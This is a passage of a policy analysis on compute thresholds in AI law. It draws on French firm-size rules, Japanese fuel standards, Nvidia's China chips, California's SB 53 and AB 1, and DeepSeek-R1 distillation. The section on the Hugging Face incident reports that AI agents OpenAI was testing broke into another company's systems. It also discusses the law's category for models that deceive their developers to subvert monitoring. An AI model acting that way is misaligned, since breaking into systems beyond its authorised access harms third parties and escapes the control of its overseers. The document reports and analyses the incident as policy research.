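The main duties did not legally depend on the headcount a firm reported on its tax return. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer version of the study, explains why reporting a false one helped firms anyway. Labor law counted part-time and temporary staff under complicated rules, and neither employees nor unions outside the firm had the information to apply them. The tax return often gave the only public figure, and firms faced no real penalty for falsifying it. The chance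 that a firm had a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when its declared staff passed 49, but hardly changed when its real workforce passed 50.

The economists still disagree. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, reply that errors in the payroll data could hide a real spike. Statisticians filled in up to 18 percent of the figures for hours worked, and agency workers are missing before 2018. But Askenazy and colleagues also rebuilt a plain headcount and found no spike there, which weakens this explanation. Aghion and colleagues argue more convincingly that the cost estimates depend mainly on how larger firms differ from smaller ones, and hardly at all on the exact number of firms at 49.

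Newer payroll data suggest a real but small effect. Mikayelyan and colleagues find no marked spike below 50 employees in 2015 or 2022, but they find somewhat more firms with 30 to 50 employees than the usual pattern predicts, and these firms grow slightly more slowly. Some employers may therefore slow their growth well before the threshold, although other features of the economy could cause the same excess. The study found no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries or replacing staff with machines to stay small. On present evidence, most of the spike at 49 comes from the headcounts firms reported on their tax returns.

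### Japanese cars that gained weight

A car's weight is harder to fake, because anyone can weigh the car. Japan has had fuel-economy standards since 1979, and they set easier targets for heavier cars, with the target falling in steps as weight rises. Under the standard that applied in the early 2000s, the target dropped by about a fifth at 1,520 kg, from 13 km per liter to 10.5. Adding weight earned a car an easier target only if it moved the car past one of these steps. Each company had to meet its targets on average across the cars it sold, so an easier target for one model helped the whole fleet comply.

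Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied every new model configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. They sorted the cars into bins 10 kg wide and counted the cars in each bin. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins where the target drops, and used the curve to predict how many cars those bins would otherwise have held. For the bin at 1,520 kg, their results imply roughly

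excess cars = actual count − count on the curve ≈ 389 − 104 = 285

The curve must include the 285 extra cars, or it would describe a market with fewer cars than Japan really had. Because the rule rewards only added weight, Ito and Sallee assume that each extra car would otherwise have been lighter, with a weight on the step just below. They raise the curve over that step until its total matches the actual number of cars. The gap between the raised curve and the actual count at each weight shows where the extra cars came from, and therefore how much weight carmakers added on average.

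These are some of the results for ordinary cars sold from 2001 to 2008:

| Weight where the target drops | Target below that weight | Target from that weight up | Cars in the bin, compared with the curve | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 km/l | 16.0 km/l | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 km/l | 13.0 km/l | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 km/l | 10.5 km/l | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
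| 1,770 kg | 10.5 km/l | 8.9 km/l | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 km/l | 7.8 km/l | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009 with steps at different weights, the spikes moved to the new steps. This is the best evidence that the rule caused them, because spikes caused by a preference for round numbers or a popular engine size would have stayed where they were.

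Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the standard, and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee value the added risk of death at about $2,000 per altered car, or $1 billion a year nationwide.

The $1 billion figure is rough because it treats 10 percent of models as 10 percent of sales. The data do not include sales, so every model counts equally, however many were sold. The 110 kg estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that no car moved up more than one weight step. A separate subsidy used the same steps from 2009, so either policy could have caused the later spikes, but the subsidy cannot explain the earlier ones.

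Japanese carmakers responded in a way that made the original problem worse. A developer avoiding a compute threshold would use less compute, which would partly serve the law's purpose if less compute means less danger. The Japanese case is therefore good evidence that companies will redesign real products to get a more lenient rule, but a poor guide to how much harm such a redesign would do in AI.

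### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls led to a faster redesign. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued new controls on selling advanced chips to China. It had already warned the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The main limit covered chips that could both perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The speed of data exchange matters because AI developers train models on large groups of chips that must constantly pass data to each other.

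Nvidia's A100 had a link of 600 gigabytes per second. The company made a version for China, the A800, with a link of 400. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. That was no more than about five weeks after the August warning. Nvidia then made a Chinese version of its newer H100, called the H800. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800's link ran at roughly half the H100's speed, as reported in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

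Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia had to get its chips below just one of them. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that companies made special chips for China with a slower link between chips but the same peak processing performance. Nvidia's A800 had two-thirds of the A100's link speed and could do arithmetic just as fast.

The US government published a revision on October 17, 2023, a little over a year after the original rule. The revision replaced the link-speed test with total processing performance, which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density, which relates that figure to the chip's area. A chip could now fall under the controls for high total performance alone or for a combination of the two. Simpson Thacher describes the density measure as an attempt to stop buyers from assembling many weaker chips into a powerful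 system. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that the calculation covers the whole circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot count several smaller chips on one board separately.

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) concluded that the A800, H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 appeared to be banned for Chinese companies. It interpreted the revised controls as a warning to chip designers not to bother building powerful chips for China, because "the rules will catch up."

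Nvidia said openly that the A800 was an alternative for Chinese customers that met the American test, so its response doesn't have to be inferred from statistics. But this is only one company's response, and it doesn't show how much the slower link hindered those customers. If they were training on thousands of chips that constantly exchanged data, the rule may have achieved part of its aim even while the A800 was on sale.

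### How sharp the step is

People have more reason to avoid a threshold that brings many duties at once, but the size of that jump explains only part of what happened in these cases. In Japan, the targets fell by 19 percent at 1,270 kg and by 12 percent at 2,020 kg, yet the spike at 2,020 kg was much larger relative to the curve. That ratio is uncertain because the curve predicts only about 17 cars there. In France, the estimated cost of hiring a 50th worker was only about 0.4 percent of the wages of 50 workers. That was enough to produce a huge spike in the tax returns, because writing 49 on a form was easy.

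Under SB 1047, all the duties would have applied at once when a model crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order used the same threshold but required only reports, so it gave developers much less reason to stay below it. The threshold figure alone is therefore a poor guide to the incentive.

A legislature could phase duties in gradually as compute increases. Ito and Sallee describe American fuel-economy rules that work somewhat like this. A car's target falls smoothly as its footprint (the area between its wheels) grows, so automakers get no large reward for reaching a particular size, but they gain a little by making any car larger. Gradual duties on compute would probably reduce bunching, but they would also give all developers a small reason to use less compute, and that effect would be harder to detect.

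### How cheaply people can change what the law measures

Nvidia could slow the link between chips without reducing their computing power, but French employers who really stayed small had to do without workers. Nvidia's easier adjustment helps explain why it responded within months, while the real effect on French firms is hard to detect.

A developer slightly over a compute threshold can get below it with a small change, such as training on less text. It can also hit its target as precisely as a Japanese carmaker, because it can stop training at whatever amount of compute it chooses.

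A developer far above the threshold would have to give up most of its compute to get below it. It might recover the lost ability with fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run, but still fall behind a rival that stays above the threshold and can make the same improvements to its larger model.

Training compute is a better target than link speed because it measures the arithmetic that trains the model. In that respect, a compute threshold is more like the revised chip rule than the original. Its weakness is that the total can leave out relevant compute. A compute rule may still count each model in a product separately, whereas the revised chip rule closes a similar gap by adding up all the chips on a board.

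### Whether people can misreport it

Training compute is hard to check, which makes it more like a French firm's headcount than a car's weight. The definition is complicated, and outsiders rarely have the information to apply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators have relied on figures that developers report themselves. French firms could leave a few employees out of their headcount under the same conditions.

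However, there are far fewer developers of large models than French employers, so a regulator could examine each one much more closely. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the French authorities check firms' sizes against reliable data such as payroll records. An AI regulator could likewise check a developer's report against the bills from the company that rented it the chips. This would be harder if the developer owned its data centers, because it would hold most of the records itself.

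A developer that misreports its compute still trains the large model but avoids the checks. That is probably worse for safety than switching to a smaller model, but regulators could fix it with better auditing and keep the thresholds.

### How fast the rule changes

Employers had plenty of time to learn the French rules, which changed little between 2000 and 2015. Japan revised its fuel-economy standards several times but kept their basic form, and carmakers moved to the new steps. The US government responded to the A800 within about a year by changing what it measured, so the chip's design no longer got around the rule.

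Under SB 1047's yearly revisions, a developer that planned a training run just below the threshold might have found the finished model above it. That risk makes aiming just below the threshold less attractive, but it also affects developers that weren't trying to avoid regulation. If the agency changed only the number, developers could aim for the new one, as the carmakers did.

Under a French reform in force since 2020, a firm takes on the duties it covers only after staying at or above the threshold for five consecutive years. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that for every 100 firms declaring 48 or 49 employees, the number declaring 50 or 51 rose from 41 in 2018 to 52 in 2022. The gap had begun to narrow before the reform took effect, so the reform can explain only part of the change. A five-year delay would make little sense for AI models, which are often replaced much sooner.

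### Why bunching in AI would be hard to see

An economist looking for bunching below a compute threshold would have little data. The French studies covered millions of firms, and the Japanese study covered more than a thousand vehicle configurations a year. Even with the 81 models that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, it would be difficult to draw a reliable curve and measure a spike against it.

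Errors in the compute figures would make the threshold's effect even harder to see. Garicano and colleagues calculated how their French distribution would look if the employment figures were less accurate. The effect of the threshold was still visible with typical errors of about 15 percent, but almost impossible to see when the typical error was a factor of about 1.6. Outside estimates of a model's undisclosed training compute could easily be that far off, so a chart of public estimates with no cluster below 10²⁶ would be weak evidence that developers had ignored the threshold.

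The most convincing test would be a change in the law. If a government doubled its threshold and the cluster of models moved up to just below the new figure, as the Japanese cars did in 2009, developers' ordinary wish to save money on computing would not explain the move.

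## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI incident it missed

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The narrower successor kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but imposed much lighter duties. It took effect in January 2026. That July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. In December, a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that most of the models his company had released that year were below the compute threshold.

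The first event gives little support to critics of size thresholds, and the second supports only part of their case, though both look like proof that the critics were right.

### Two tests and two tiers of duties

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good answers) or other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

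Counting affiliates stops a large company from qualifying as a small one by moving its research into a subsidiary. The definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing the developer itself used, so a hospital that spends $50,000 fine-tuning someone else's frontier model probably takes on no duties. The statute doesn't mention the compute used for a larger model when a developer trains a smaller one on its outputs, so distillation probably remains a way to get a capable model under the compute threshold, as it would have been under SB 1047.

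Smaller frontier developers have few duties. With each new frontier model they must publish a report giving their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or silence or punish safety staff who report dangers.

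Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Its release reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

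None of this specifies how safe a company's model has to be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

SB 53's light duties weaken the argument that thresholds push developers toward smaller models, even for small companies planning a model slightly above the threshold, where the argument should be strongest. SB 53 requires such a company to publish a page of product information, report incidents and be honest, and few founders would shrink a training run to avoid that. A large company has more to do, but one framework covers all its frontier models, so keeping a single model below the threshold saves only the work specific to that model. The Legislature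 also found that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, which further reduces the added work.

The revenue test creates another threshold, at $500 million. A company would rarely benefit from staying below it, because it would have to turn away customers. Oddly, though, a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and had nothing to sell yet would owe only the lighter duties.

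Customers have even less reason to switch models, because SB 53 puts no duty on deployers and sets no waiting period. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model.

### What the amendments took out

Earlier versions of the bill covered more. The Assembly committee's analysis, dated September 11, 2025, lists thirteen ways that recent amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

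One amendment excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Before it, the bill could also reach a covered company's smaller models, which made it partly an entity-based rule. Now a company can be a large frontier developer because of one very large model, but not have to write a release report for its next model if that one falls below the threshold. The change seems to have drawn little attention in 2025, when people still expected the best models to be the ones with the most compute.

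Another amendment raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Others removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The Legislature also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, a change that mattered the following summer.

The amendments also made the definitions harder to update. In July 2025 the bill still let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law leaves that to the Legislature, and the state's technology department only advises it in a yearly report, first due by January 1, 2027. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, criticizes the law for this.

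The law also gives the department criteria for a definition, which are listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. Training compute does well on early determination and simplicity, but less well on outside verification.

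Legislators knew the compute threshold would become outdated. The committee analysis warns that better training methods could let developers build catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. The statute says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Neither passage describes the situation Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which the models below the threshold came from one of the leading companies.

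SB 53's choices also matter outside California, because a state that copied its definitions would probably have copied their gaps. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, which, like California's, concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, say that SB 53 inspired both laws. They treat the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

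### Which condition the Hugging Face break-in failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hundreds of agents took part, according to a lawyer interviewed for Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

The state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analyzed the bill, says it is unclear whether this attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. She says so on the official page for her proposal to amend the law, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

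"Threshold" is an ambiguous word in a law that also has a compute threshold. It could mean that OpenAI's model used too little compute to count as a frontier model, or that the break-in did the wrong kind of harm. The text of the statute answers most of the question. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What happens | What else the law requires | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
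| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | Arguable |

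The break-in doesn't fall under the first three headings because each requires more harm than it is reported to have caused. Nobody has reported that it killed or injured anyone, or that it did anything close to $1 billion of damage. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as catastrophic conduct only when the potential harm is that large. OpenAI would have had nothing to report under these headings even if the compute threshold had been zero.

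The case for a duty to report therefore rests on deception, which requires no injury. The agents would have had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company isn't the same as deceiving one's own developer, although agents might do both. The exemption for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. Lawyers could argue either side, so "unclear" is a fair description of the law even though the state reached a firm answer.

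The compute threshold could also have kept the break-in from being reportable. SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents that involve one of its frontier models, and merely encourages reports about smaller ones. Establishing whether the agents ran on a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would require OpenAI's own figures. Even with a lower threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it found the required harm or deception.

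The incident is poor evidence against size-based rules. SB 53 missed it because of how the law defines a reportable event, and an application-based rule with the same definition would have missed it too. The amendment that made some incidents reportable only if they cause actual harm probably mattered more than the 10²⁶ compute threshold.

The law did give the state one way to learn about this kind of danger beforehand. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a frontier model circumvents oversight during internal use, and the confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services also cover internal use. The state could therefore be entitled to an assessment of the risk but not to a report when such an incident occurred.

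### Claude models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He credited better algorithms, which now let Anthropic get more capability from the same amount of computation.

Many of SB 53's duties depend on the individual model, so a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs no release report. Anthropic does not legally have to apply its framework to that model, and if the model caused deaths, Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report the incident. Anthropic can do all of this voluntarily, as leading developers did before the law existed. Some of its models may also be above the threshold, since McCandlish said "most". If those include the most capable ones, the law still covers the models that worry legislators most.

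McCandlish's disclosure supports Newsom's and Hooker's criticism much better than any evidence either of them had in 2024. Hooker's leaderboard could not show that a model below a legal threshold would be near the frontier. Claude models are among the most capable in the world, and most of those released in one year were below 10²⁶. A fixed compute threshold can miss powerful models within a few years of its adoption.

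The incentive argument holds, though, only if the law led Anthropic to train at least some of these models with less compute than it otherwise would have. Nothing in McCandlish's statement suggests that it did. Anthropic could have released the same models at the same size even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

Better algorithms don't fully explain the low totals either, because Anthropic could have put the savings into stronger models. A company of its size can afford a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which would have cost about $70 million in chips by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate. Ordinary business reasons could explain why it chose a smaller run. A model with fewer parameters costs less per use, and a company that releases several models a year has to divide its computing power among those models and its research. These reasons are at least as plausible as a wish to avoid SB 53, since avoiding it would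 have saved Anthropic very little.

Anthropic's policy positions also count against avoidance. The company supported SB 53 when the bill was before the Assembly, and it has since proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. It would be unlikely to propose this if it were keeping its models below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid the law.

### What would separate efficiency from avoidance

The most useful evidence would be the exact compute total for each model. If developers were just training more efficiently, the totals should be scattered, for example at 2 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵, depending on how each developer balanced cost and quality. If they were avoiding the law, several totals should be at 9 × 10²⁵ or slightly higher. McCandlish's statement is consistent with both patterns because it covers only which side of the threshold most of the models are on.

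A company's own forecasts would help in judging individual cases. Before a large run, developers commonly train smaller models to predict how much more compute would improve the large one. If a developer forecast that raising a run from 9.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $20 million and bring in $200 million, but stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ anyway, its decision would need explaining. If it forecast almost no gain from going further, stopping would be normal engineering.

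A run planned before September 2025 can't have been a response to SB 53's passage, but it could have been a response to the 10²⁶ threshold, which President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047 had already used. Developers have known for years that a legislature might adopt that number. A sudden change in their plans when SB 53 passed would be suspicious, but the absence of one would rule out only a recent response.

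Outsiders can more easily check how a developer treats its models on each side of the threshold. A developer gains almost nothing by staying under it if a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations gets the same tests and published risk assessment as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If the developer stops testing the smaller model, that doesn't prove it chose the size for legal reasons, but the public loses the protection either way.

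Internal messages about the threshold would be the most direct proof of why a developer chose a certain training budget, and only someone with legal powers is likely to see them. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). That investigation concerns what the models did, so an inquiry into the training budget would need different records, such as the planning documents for the run.

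### Pressure for a stronger law

OpenAI was among the first to ask for changes to SB 53. In August 2026, about a month after the break-in, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face attack.

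Newsom's administration followed on November 18 with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", written in consultation with four outside experts. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now set themselves. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the plan as including "baseline standards for all AI developers", which sounds broader than a rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

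Some of these ideas were in SB 1047. Newsom has said vetoing it was "the right decision at the time", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), which republished a report by the news service CalMatters. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now wants the law to require more companies to write safety plans and report incidents.

On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite much of SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would lower the compute line to 10²⁵ FLOP. These are some of the main changes:

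| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line for a frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | One |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
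| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside assessment of large developers | The company describes how it uses outside assessors | The state assigns evaluators to work inside the company |

AB 1 fixes two separate problems. It widens the definition of a reportable incident, which deals with the Hugging Face case. Bauer-Kahan says the new definition would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. The bill also changes the compute threshold, which deals with the models that McCandlish described. If it changed only the threshold, OpenAI could repeat the summer's events and still argue that it had nothing to report.

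### The argument over 10²⁵

A tenfold cut in the threshold would cover any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also match the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so developers selling in both California and the EU could use one calculation. A large developer would have to give up far more compute than before to avoid the law. For example, it would have to cut the compute for a planned model of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by nearly nine-tenths.

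The lower line would age too. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will fall to 10²⁵ in

years = log(10) ÷ log(g)

If the requirement halves every year (g = 2), this takes about 3.3 years, and if it falls to a third each year, about 2.1. These rates are only examples, but they suggest that lowering the line by a factor of ten gives the state a few more years. Developers may well use their gains to build better models, keeping their frontier models above the line, but the capabilities that worry legislators today would still become available below it.

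David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a lower threshold burdens smaller firms, and the objection has some merit. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million. On the price trend they cite, the figure would be about half that by the end of 2026. Many startups can raise that much, so a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold alone would no longer exempt small companies.

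The usual reply is that the law can exempt small companies by also testing company size. Anthropic's proposal applies the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to large developers, so the lower threshold would not bring a startup that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the law. AB 1 puts its strongest requirements, including the evaluators inside the company, only on developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A startup with a total research budget of $15 million would be far below that. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, argues that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories.

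That answers most of Sacks's objection, but part of it still applies to AB 1. Some of the bill's requirements apply to every frontier developer, and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would make many more companies frontier developers. Under SB 53, complying with the lower tier's requirements cost almost nothing. AB 1 would probably add faster incident reports, and Bauer-Kahan's summary can be read as requiring even small frontier developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using or releasing it. For a company with twelve employees, a serious assessment could cost a noticeable share of what it spent on training. Unlike SB 53, AB 1 might therefore give such a company a reason to train just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Keeping the lower tier's requirements as light as they are now, or adopting Anthropic's version, would remove most of that reason.

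Congress could make the dispute irrelevant. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and California's Legislature resumes work on its own bills in January.

If California lowers its threshold to 10²⁵, researchers will be able to test for avoidance as they did with Japanese carmakers. A cluster of large developers' models just under 10²⁵ soon after the change would point to avoidance. If the developers kept training at 4 × 10²⁵ or 7 × 10²⁵ and accepted the duties, it would be much harder to argue that they had stayed below the old threshold to avoid them.

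## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models: what smaller models can do and how safe they are

Moving to models below a threshold is harmful only if those models can replace larger ones and are no safer. DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for checking both conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek trained it with much less compute than the EU and California thresholds, then used its answers to train six smaller models.

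### A strong model at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it had released a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

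That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about twelve times as much compute, yet the base version of V3 beat Llama's on most of the tests in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used H800s, chips Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 2,000 chips would process the training text in about eight weeks. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, rated V3 almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5 on a scale where the best result of the period is 100.

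DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to make V3 write out long reasoning before it answered. For each mathematics or programming question, the model produced 16 answers and a program checked the results. The training method scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, and the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 rounds, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

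This trial version, R1-Zero, tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected examples, a figure from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. Finally, DeepSeek used another round of reinforcement learning to try to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

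Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the version of R1 it released in May 2025. If that figure is comparable with the calculation for V3, the extra training increased total compute by about a fifth, while the AIME score rose fivefold. OpenAI's o1 had shown the same pattern a few months before.

### How R1's answers trained smaller models

To make the distilled models, DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning to train six existing open models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had already collected, most of them questions with worked solutions. Four of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model predicted the solutions one token at a time, and the training software adjusted its parameters to make the actual text more likely. DeepSeek did not also train these models by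 trial and error.

It is also cheap. Suppose the average example had 5,000 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters went through the whole set twice, which makes 8 billion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That would be less than a two-thousandth of R1's own total.

Guo and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, which was to apply reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on single attempts:

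| Test | 32B model, direct reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation did better on every test and came fairly close to R1 on most. A likely reason is that a weaker model rarely produces good reasoning for the training to reward, whereas R1's examples already contain it.

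Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Few people could have replaced GPT-4o with it, though, because the AIME tests one narrow skill, which its training examples taught.

The 32-billion-parameter model has fewer parameters than R1, but a compute threshold would treat the two almost identically. Alibaba trained the Qwen model underlying the smaller one on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3 required.

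Distillation can still produce a more capable model below a threshold. A company could train a covered model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then fine-tune a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the first model's answers. The second model would be better than you would expect from its own compute, and its developer would generally not have to count the compute used to train the first. But somebody has to train the large model first, and that developer takes on all the duties of the law, so a developer that wants to avoid those duties altogether has to distill somebody else's large model.

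A model can learn from another model's outputs without anyone planning it. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3 may have indirectly gained knowledge from those models. Part of V3's ability may therefore come from the compute used to train OpenAI's models.

### How many months behind

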